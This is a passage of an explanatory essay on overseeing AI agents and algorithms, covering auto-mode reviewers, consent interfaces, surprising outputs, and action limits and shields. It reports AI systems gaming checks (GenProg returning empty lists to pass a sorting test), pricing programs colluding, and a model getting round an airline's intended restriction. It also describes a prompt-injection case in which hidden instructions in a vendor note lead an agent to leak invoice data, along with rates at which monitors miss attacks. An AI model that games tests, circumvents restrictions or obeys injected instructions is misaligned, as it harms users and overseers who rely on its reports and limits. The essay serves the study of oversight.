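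Anthropic's other evidence is more mixed. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The auto mode figure could also be lower just because the safety systems flagged a larger share of trivial incidents in that mode.

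In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Anthropic's figure for attacks that succeeded against its latest models without the reviewer was only 0.09 per cent. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer missed 12 per cent of Apollo's synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

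In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent prepares to overwrite the project's shared history. The request seems to cover this, though the developer may never have imagined it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* makes the general point that the same action can be acceptable or forbidden depending on what the user has authorised. Even a reviewer that recognised every dangerous command would still have to judge whether the user had authorised it.

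In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Other companies are moving in this direction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey by Michael and Roesner, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails.

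Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that a business runs on. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that people stop about one dangerous command in seven, unless people review rare, important changes more carefully than a tester reviews her sixtieth prompt. They probably do, but the experiment didn't measure this.

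### A harmless step in a forbidden task

Even an attentive reviewer can approve something harmful if the prompt shows only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

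That request looks normal because the user expects the agent to send a file, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The harm comes from the source of the file's contents, which the agent chose several steps earlier. Studying the prompt for longer wouldn't help a reviewer, because the prompt doesn't show that source.

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to supply it. A separate program records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account. Let $L(z)$ be the set of sources behind a file $z$. When the agent writes a new file $z'$ from the inputs $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the program records that

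$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1)\cup\dots\cup L(z_k),$$

so the new file inherits every source of everything that went into it. (The permitted totals also come from the raw rows, so the program has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it made it from.) The ledger shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence that connects them. In the example, this sentence tells the reviewer that the attachment contains material from the raw rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, which is left to the reviewer to decide.

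A study with 80 volunteers compared the ledger with three simpler interfaces. Twenty people used each interface, and each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Sound actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
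| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well help, but the study is too small to establish that. The ledger showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display.

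Participants also saw only correct statements about consequences. In practice, the recording program has to work out the consequences, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the reviewer sees a screen that suggests nothing is wrong.

### What 10,000 approvals would catch and cost

The study's rates give a rough idea of what each interface would mean at work. Here $q$ is the share of actions that are unsafe, while $m$ and $b$ are again the rates at which the reviewer misses bad ones and blocks good ones. For $N$ proposed actions at $d$ seconds per decision:

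$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unsafe actions stopped} &= Nq(1-m)\\
\text{sound actions refused} &= N(1-q)b\\
\text{hours of review} &= \frac{Nd}{3600}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are unsafe. With the short description, the reviewer stops $200 \times 0.45 = 90$ of the unsafe actions and wrongly refuses about 817 of the 9,800 sound ones. At 16.3 seconds each, the decisions take about 45 hours. With the ledger, the reviewer stops about 152 unsafe actions, wrongly refuses about 1,388 sound ones, and spends about 92 hours. (Both totals use median times, so a few very slow decisions would push them up.)

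For each extra unsafe action that the reviewer stops by using the ledger, she therefore also refuses about nine more sound ones and spends another 45 minutes. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action would have leaked a company's invoices, but not if it would have misnamed a file. A wrongful refusal also does much less harm here than in a benefits office, since the agent can usually try again. With either interface, though, only about one refusal in ten would be correct, and a user who noticed this might reasonably start to trust the agent over her own suspicions.

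Real reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe actions than the study's participants did. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, so participants who checked carefully found a problem half the time. If only 2 per cent of actions were unsafe, a reviewer would see 49 safe actions for each unsafe one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are that rare.

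Anthropic's figures also suggest that reviewers may catch fewer than the calculated 90 of the 200 unsafe actions. In the calculation for the short description, the reviewer refuses about 9 per cent of all actions, whereas Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent. If reviewers stopped unsafe actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would catch 27 of the 200, and at the rate for people who had already seen 50 prompts, only 10. Anthropic's test used planted commands rather than Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, so these figures are only a reason to be cautious about relying on the 90.

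Hossain and colleagues also tried their recording program without a reviewer, having it block every action that it classed as a violation or couldn't assess. One agent then did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues would still have people review cases where the program lacks the evidence to decide. Reviewers would get far fewer prompts, but each would be harder to judge.

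### Faster review and false confidence

Designers usually try to help reviewers by making the trace, the record of what an agent did, easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with an agent that looks things up on the web. Participants checked finished answers rather than approving individual actions, but they faced a similar problem, finding one bad step among many plausible ones.

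In an early study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display. It listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and some with the ordinary trace. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace.

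But accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 to 77 per cent. The published percentages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Confidence rose most when people were mistaken. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the clearer one. These are rough estimates because the study had so few participants, but faster review is not worth having if it makes people more confident in their mistakes.

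Hossain and colleagues found a more encouraging result. People's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the plain log. The difference may be due to what the displays contained. The ledger's statements came from an independent record and were always correct in the experiment. The other display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own trace indicated it had been met, even if the trace was wrong. Hossain and colleagues accept that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias their ledger is meant to prevent. They propose showing reviewers some deliberately wrong summaries next, to test whether they notice.

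## How algorithms reach conclusions their programmers did not anticipate

People who test reviewers by planting dangerous commands or false summaries can only plant ones they have thought of. But programs also make mistakes that nobody anticipated, and sometimes produce equally unexpected good answers. A program only carries out its instructions, so if a programmer wrote all of them, it isn't obvious how the result could surprise her.

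### Whether a machine can surprise its maker

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in 1843, in long notes she published with her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage had designed this mechanical computer but not built it. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the passage from her *Notes by the Translator*.

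Ada Lovelace did expect people to learn something from the engine. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes her prediction that putting mathematics into a form the engine could handle would throw new light on the subject. But on this account, the people preparing the work, rather than the engine, make the discoveries.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered a variant of Ada Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought that people who denied that machines could surprise us were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

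Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. Trying all of the roughly $10^{16}$ possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. His challenge was to people who saw only the replies, as most reviewers do. Someone who had the program could have worked out any single reply, though slowly.

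The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* objects that Turing replaced a claim about originating things with a claim about surprise. This is a fair criticism of his answer to Lovelace, since a roll of the dice can surprise people without originating anything. But surprise matters more in practice to a person reviewing an algorithm's output, who has to deal with that output whether or not the machine originated it.

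Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, which are false results from a machine that works as its makers intended. An engineer who looks for a fault after an error of conclusion won't find one. Turing expected any method of drawing general conclusions from examples to go wrong occasionally.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

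The argument became more practical in 1960, when programs had started to learn. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program of this kind gives each position a value

$$V = w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + \dots + w_nf_n,$$

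where the $f_i$ are factors such as pieces lost or freedom to move, and the $w_i$ are the weights they carry. A learning program also goes back over past games and changes the weights to fit those it won. The programmer chose the factors but not the final weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, according to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who can't feel the position of his own legs, and so falls over. The operator can switch the machine off but doesn't know when to. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.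 He concluded that people who can't intervene in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* that September. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its programmer. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose weights nobody knew.

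Arthur Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him telling Wiener that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In a passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

The two men hardly disagreed about the facts. Samuel hadn't known the right weights, so he can't have put them in, but he did put in the procedure that found them. His claim is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions. But then it is true of every program, and it isn't very reassuring, because the bottle factory's bankruptcy also follows from its owner's instructions. About twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with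 the dangers of automation".

### Foreseen, derivable and approved

Much of this dispute arises because "anticipated" can mean several things. Suppose a program $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y = f(x)$.

- **Foreseen:** the programmer had thought of $y$ before the program produced it.
- **Derivable:** somebody with the program, the input and enough time could have worked out $y$.
- **Approved:** $y$ belongs to a class of outputs that the programmer had decided to accept, perhaps without ever thinking of $y$ itself.

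When a shopkeeper multiplies two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, the manufacturer hasn't foreseen the answer. But anyone can work it out with a pencil, and the manufacturer approved all correct multiplication results as a class. Nobody complains that the answer was unforeseen, so a lack of foresight can't be what makes an output bad.

Samuel was right that outputs can be derived, even those of a learned rule, if the person deriving them also has the training data and any random numbers the training program used. Wiener was right that programmers don't foresee many outputs, and that deriving them may take too long to help. Neither point establishes whether the programmer would have approved a given output. Problems arise when she wouldn't have, or when she described the class of approved outputs so loosely that it includes some she would have rejected.

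### More cases than a person can examine

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves and a game lasts around 150 moves, which gives roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences. No computer can examine them all, so AlphaGo had to select which ones to examine.

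Silver, Huang and colleagues explain how it did this in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). One neural network, which had learned from games between strong human players, gave each move $a$ a probability $P(a)$ that an expert would play it. Other parts of the program estimated who was winning in the positions that followed. The search then repeatedly tried the move with the highest value of

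$$Q(a) + u(a), \qquad u(a) \propto \frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the sequences already examined through that move, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the second term favours moves that look human. It shrinks as the search returns to a move, so results count for more and more. A move that almost no expert would consider can therefore come out on top if the positions after it turn out well.

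This happened with move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals would normally play at that stage. DeepMind's researchers later said that the program had put the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. None of them had foreseen the move, and they could have derived it only by running the search. But they had certainly approved the class of moves it belonged to, since they wanted moves that win. In that respect it was much like the product on the calculator.

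### A stand-in for the intended quantity

American health systems use programs to identify patients who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one of these programs at a large hospital. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Medical records don't contain a figure for need, so the developers had trained the program to predict each patient's cost, which insurers do record.

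The program predicted cost well for Black and white patients alike, and race wasn't one of its inputs. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among those whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions. This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

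Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care in a year. One gets all of it. The other lives far from the clinic, can't easily take time off work, and gets only $7,000 worth. A program that uses predicted cost to measure need would score the second patient as 30 per cent less needy, even if it predicted cost perfectly. Better training wouldn't help, because it would only bring the prediction closer to $7,000.

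The developers had approved an algorithm that predicted cost accurately, and it did, but they would hardly have approved a ranking that penalised people for having had too little care. One patient's score would not have alerted a reviewer to the problem. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. The bias fell much further, by 84 per cent on the researchers' measure, when they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead.

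### The letter of an objective

The developers of the health score chose a poor target because the right one was missing from the data. A programmer can also choose a target that sounds right but leaves something out. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In digital evolution, a computer makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, keeps those that score best, and repeats this many times.

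One of their examples concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software in this way. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. A test like this can count the neighbouring pairs that are the wrong way round:

$$E(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \text{the number of } i \text{ for which } y_i > y_{i+1}.$$

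The score $E$ counts adjacent pairs that are in the wrong order, so a perfect score is $E=0$. The list 3, 1, 2 has one such pair and the list 1, 2, 3 has none. An empty list also has none, because it has no pairs. GenProg's repaired program got a perfect score by returning an empty list every time.

The empty list was easy to derive, and a careful tester might have foreseen it. She could have prevented it by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input. People tend not to think of such answers because they already know what sorting is for, whereas GenProg kept whatever scored well. A reviewer who saw one of the empty lists would have rejected the repair at once, but one who saw only the test results would have seen a perfect score.

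### Programs that respond to each other

Sometimes nobody can find the surprise by studying one program, however thoroughly, because it arises between two. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which competing sellers left their prices to learning programs. Each program kept a table of values $Q(s,p)$, its estimate of what it would earn over time by charging price $p$ after last round's prices $s$. After a round that brought in profit $\pi$ and led to new prices $s'$, it updated the entry:

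$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The programs mostly charged the price with the highest estimated value and occasionally tried a random one. They couldn't message each other, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

To see how competitive the market became, the researchers calculated

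$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}}-\pi_{\text{competition}}},$$

which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist would. The result was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If full competition would earn each seller $10 a day and a monopoly $20, they were making $17 to $19.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and over several rounds both raised their prices to roughly their earlier level. A seller therefore gained little by undercutting its rival, which is how human cartels keep prices up.

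Each seller's programmer had approved prices that increase profit. Neither programmer could have predicted the outcome from her own code, because it also depended on the other's code. A manager who authorised each price would have been no better able to predict it, because each price would have looked similar to the previous day's and to the competitor's.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. The market was very simple, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take centuries if prices changed once a day.

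### An agent's choice of means

Because a software agent chooses its own steps, it can reach a goal in a way nobody expected. Anthropic described one such case when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The case came from a standard test in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent. A customer in difficulty wanted to change a flight on the cheapest type of ticket. The airline's rules didn't allow this, so the test's designers expected the agent to refuse.

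The model instead proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight, because the rules let customers move to a better cabin and allowed flight changes for tickets in that cabin. The test counted this as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of it. Anthropic called the solution legitimate, but acknowledged that finding clever ways round intended restrictions could be a fault in other settings.

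Both steps were allowed, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time would probably have approved them. The airline would have approved the combination if its rule was meant to sell upgrades, but not if it was meant to stop people changing cheap tickets. The written rules didn't settle this, so the test designers had to decide what they approved of after seeing the output. The same lack of foresight can weaken limits that people set in advance.

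### Trades at 250 times the market price

A court faced a similar question about two trading programs, with much more money at stake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing orders on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but failed to update this program to match. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and over the next six days the existing orders ran low.

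The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out the rest of the chain:

1. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it.
2. It automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price.
3. A trading firm called B2C2 had a program that based its prices on other people's orders. When there were too few, it used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written in: 10 bitcoin for one ether.
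4. The exchange matched these orders in 13 trades, at around 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side has made a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

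Four of the five judges examined the programmer's state of mind as the best guide to why the program had made the offer, because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that anyone accepting such an offer would be doing so by mistake, and whether he was acting to take advantage of it. He didn't have to foresee the exact mistake, only the type. They also counted anything he or B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades, because otherwise a firm could discover a fault in the market and leave its program running to profit from it.

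B2C2 won on this test. Boonen had included the fallback price mainly so that the program would always have a number to work from and B2C2 would be protected if something strange happened. He had first set it very high, then lowered it to 50 and finally to 10. He knew the offer might appear if other orders ran out, but he saw no real possibility that anyone would accept it. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and that they were not mistaken about the terms.

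Boonen had foreseen and approved the offer, but the trades surprised him. He couldn't have predicted them from his program alone, because they also depended on Quoine's passwords, loans and software for closing accounts. Quoine had approved purchases at the best available price but hadn't expected that price to be 10 bitcoin.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought it unreasonable to ask what a programmer knew months before the trades. Boonen could hardly have predicted these particular trades, or been certain that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a trader would have thought on seeing the trades and the market. The answer was plain from B2C2's own reaction the next morning, when Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed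 the trades to be undone, since nobody had suggested that this would harm anyone else.

The disagreement is partly about human review. Mance would in effect have let people reject the result once they saw it. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't negotiated a right to review or cancel the results, so the court shouldn't add one afterwards. This is a reasonable position for professional traders, who need to know that a completed trade will stand.

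Relying on what the programmer knew has an awkward side effect, because a court will find less knowledge if he gave little thought to what his program might do. To limit this, judges treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, and they can sometimes set a contract aside if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake. But the party asking them to set it aside must also prove unconscionable conduct, which Quoine couldn't do.

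The judgment also doesn't settle how the law should treat programs that learn from data. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a firm makes contracts through a system that isn't deterministic. Boonen could explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin. If a model had learned its prices from old trades, its programmer might never have chosen any price, and a court would learn very little by asking her to explain one.

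### Mistakes and discoveries look alike

A reviewer who sees an unexpected output doesn't yet know whether the program has made a mistake or found something better than what she would have done.

Move 37 shows how hard this can be even for experts. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the English broadcast, said he didn't know whether it was a good move or a bad one. His co-presenter thought it was a mistake. If AlphaGo had needed their authorisation, they might well have refused it. AlphaGo went on to win, and professionals came to admire the move. (Winning a game doesn't prove that every move in it was good, but few players would now call this one a blunder.)

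Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move that AlphaGo's search had rated very unlikely. AlphaGo answered with a series of moves that also looked strange to the commentators, but this time they were bad, and Lee won. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the mistake came at move 79, when the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. A reviewer who had learned from the second game to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have approved these as well, and for several moves she would have seen no sign of the mistake in the program's estimate.

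How much a surprise should worry her depends on how often good outputs are surprising too. Let $q$ again be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the share of the wrong ones that surprise her, and $g$ the share of the good ones that do. The probability that a surprising output is wrong is

$$\frac{qh}{qh+(1-q)g}.$$

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the good ones surprise her. Then 10 wrong outputs and 49 good ones surprise her, so only about 17 per cent of the surprising outputs are wrong. She should look more closely at all 59, but refusing them all would block nearly five good outputs for every bad one. That ratio may get worse as the program improves, because it will produce more good outputs that she wouldn't have thought of.

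In this example, the reviewer also misses the 10 errors that don't surprise her. Real programs make such errors too. A health score that understates how sick a patient is looks like any other score, and a price that two programs have pushed up looks like a normal market price, so a reviewer who looks only for odd results will approve both.

A person reviewing an algorithm's output needs something besides her own expectations to compare it with if she is to tell an error from a discovery. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the patients' chronic conditions, and Quoine could use the price of ether on other exchanges. The only convincing way to check AlphaGo's move 37 was to play on, and the worst possible result was losing a game of Go. An insurer can't test a surprising refusal of treatment that way, because a patient would have to go without the treatment.

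## Limiting what a system may do instead of reviewing each decision

An insurer can prevent its program from unexpectedly refusing a patient's claim by giving it a login that can only approve claims or pass them to a nurse. If the program marks a claim for refusal, rightly or wrongly, the claim goes to the nurse's queue, and at that point the patient has lost only time. Nobody at the insurer has to predict that result or understand how the program produced it.

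### A permitted set for every situation

Let $s$ be the situation a program faces, including what it has already done, and let $f(s)$ be the action it chooses. An action limit gives every situation a permitted set $A(s)$. Something outside the program, such as the payment system or the operating system, checks the choice and carries out

$$a = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } f(s)\in A(s)\\ a_0(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

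where $a_0(s)$ is a permitted fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

The insurer might let the program approve or refer claims up to $500, but only refer larger ones. The program then can't pay a large claim by itself, whether programmers wrote $f$ by hand or a training program derived it from old cases, and even if $f$ has a fault that nobody has noticed. How often a reviewer catches the program's mistakes depends on what kind they are, but the payment system only compares the claim amount with the limit, so the limit holds however the program reached its choice.

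An action limit doesn't prevent bad choices within the permitted set. A faulty program could approve every claim under $500, which at 2,000 claims a day might cost the insurer nearly $1 million. But $s$ includes the payments already made, so the insurer can cap their total too. The payment system could accept an approval only if it keeps the day's total at or below $200,000; otherwise, the permitted set contains only referral. This limits what the program can pay out in a day even though the insurer can't predict which claims it will get wrong.

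Something outside the algorithm has to enforce the limit. The safety researcher whose agent deleted her email had also set a rule, but only as an instruction to the model.

### Lists of what is allowed and lists of what is forbidden

People can write a permitted set in two ways. An allow-list names the permitted actions, and the system blocks everything else. A deny-list names the forbidden actions, and the system permits everything else. If $U$ is everything the program could technically do, an allow-list $P$ gives $A = P$, while a deny-list $B$ gives

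$$A = U \setminus B,$$

which means everything in $U$ that isn't in $B$.

An allow-list and a deny-list can permit exactly the same actions when they are first written, but they treat unforeseen actions differently. Suppose the insurer later connects its program to a system that can suspend a customer's policy. The program could suspend policies immediately under a deny-list containing only "refuse", but it couldn't do so under an allow-list containing only "approve" and "refer" until somebody added "suspend".

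A gap in an allow-list therefore blocks something harmless or useful, which raises $b$ in the notation used for reviewers, and a gap in a deny-list lets something harmful through, which raises $m$. When an allow-list blocks useful work, someone soon complains, but people may not notice a missing entry in a deny-list until the harm has happened.

An allow-list can leave room for good surprises. AlphaGo could only play legal moves, and its surprising move 37 was legal. If its programmers had permitted only the moves that professionals often play, AlphaGo couldn't have played it. The programmers could safely allow every legal move because none of them can hurt anybody.

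But an allow-list restricts little if one of its entries is very broad. If a developer lets a coding agent run any Python program, the agent can delete files, send data to a stranger, or do anything else a Python program can do. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code drop such blanket permissions when a user switches to auto mode, but keep narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies up code. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to drop will always be incomplete. Because that list is a deny-list, any dangerous permission missing from it stays in force.

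Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, contrast the defaults of two coding agents. Aider puts no barrier around the agent, while Codex runs it in an isolated environment without network access. They describe open defaults as convenient but prone to incidents, and closed defaults as safe but obstructive.

### A limit on average harm

Researchers who train programs by trial and error often limit harm on average instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A constrained decision problem adds costs and a budget $d$ for them:

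$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\leq d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the program's policy, or way of choosing actions, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over many runs with that policy. Joshua Achiam and three co-authors published a well-known method for such problems, Constrained Policy Optimization, in 2017. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites it.

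Let a disaster have a cost of 1, let everything else cost nothing, and set $d$ to 0.01. A policy that causes a disaster in 1 per cent of runs has an expected cost of

$$0.01\times 1 + 0.99\times 0 = 0.01,$$

which is within the budget. Over 10,000 runs, that policy would cause about 100 disasters without breaking the constraint. If it earned an average reward of 101 per run and a policy without disasters earned 100, the solution to the problem would be the policy with the disasters.

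The constraint also treats this policy as equal to one that causes 0.01 damage in every run. Most people would rather have a scratch on every car than a fatal crash in one car in a hundred.

A smaller budget makes disasters rarer but still permits some. Setting $d$ to zero would rule them out (if costs can't be negative), but no number of trials can prove that the probability of a disaster is exactly zero. A program that learns about costs only by incurring them may also need to cause a few disasters before it learns to avoid them.

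A hard limit doesn't involve an average at all. It requires

$$a_t\in A(s_t)\quad\text{for every step } t \text{ of every run}.$$

A limit on average harm makes sense when small harms add up and someone can remedy them, as with fuel use or late deliveries, but it is a poor way to prohibit a harm entirely.

### Working backwards from the disaster

A hard limit is easy to write for an action that causes harm immediately, as a payment can, but harder to write for one that looks harmless and makes harm unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

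Their solution is a separate program called a shield, which restricts the learning program's actions. An engineer builds it in four steps:

1. **Model the surroundings.** The engineer describes, roughly, which states the system can be in and which states could follow each action. The model needs no probabilities, only what is possible.
2. **Write the safety rule.** It states that something bad must never happen. It can cover single states ("the tank never overflows") or sequences ("once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds").
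3. **Find the states from which safety can always be kept.** A computer starts with every state that obeys the rule. It deletes any state in which every action could lead to a state outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.
4. **Remove the actions that could leave those states.** Whatever remains is the permitted set.

In symbols, let $N(s,a)$ be all the states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. If $W_0$ is the set of states that obey the rule, each round of deletion gives

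$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } N(s,a)\subseteq W_k\,\}.$$

When a round changes nothing, the computer has found the final set $W$, and the shield permits

$$A(s)=\{\,a : N(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}.$$

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game in which the surroundings are the opponent and always make the worst move the model allows. A state belongs to $W$ only if the system can win from there whatever the opponent does. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if, according to the model, the system could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation after taking it.

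An engineer can put the shield before the learning program, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it passes on safe choices and replaces unsafe ones. The second arrangement also works with a program that has finished training, and that program needs no information about the shield. The shield has to stay in place after training because the program may still choose unsafe actions.

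### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the engineers want a program that learns.

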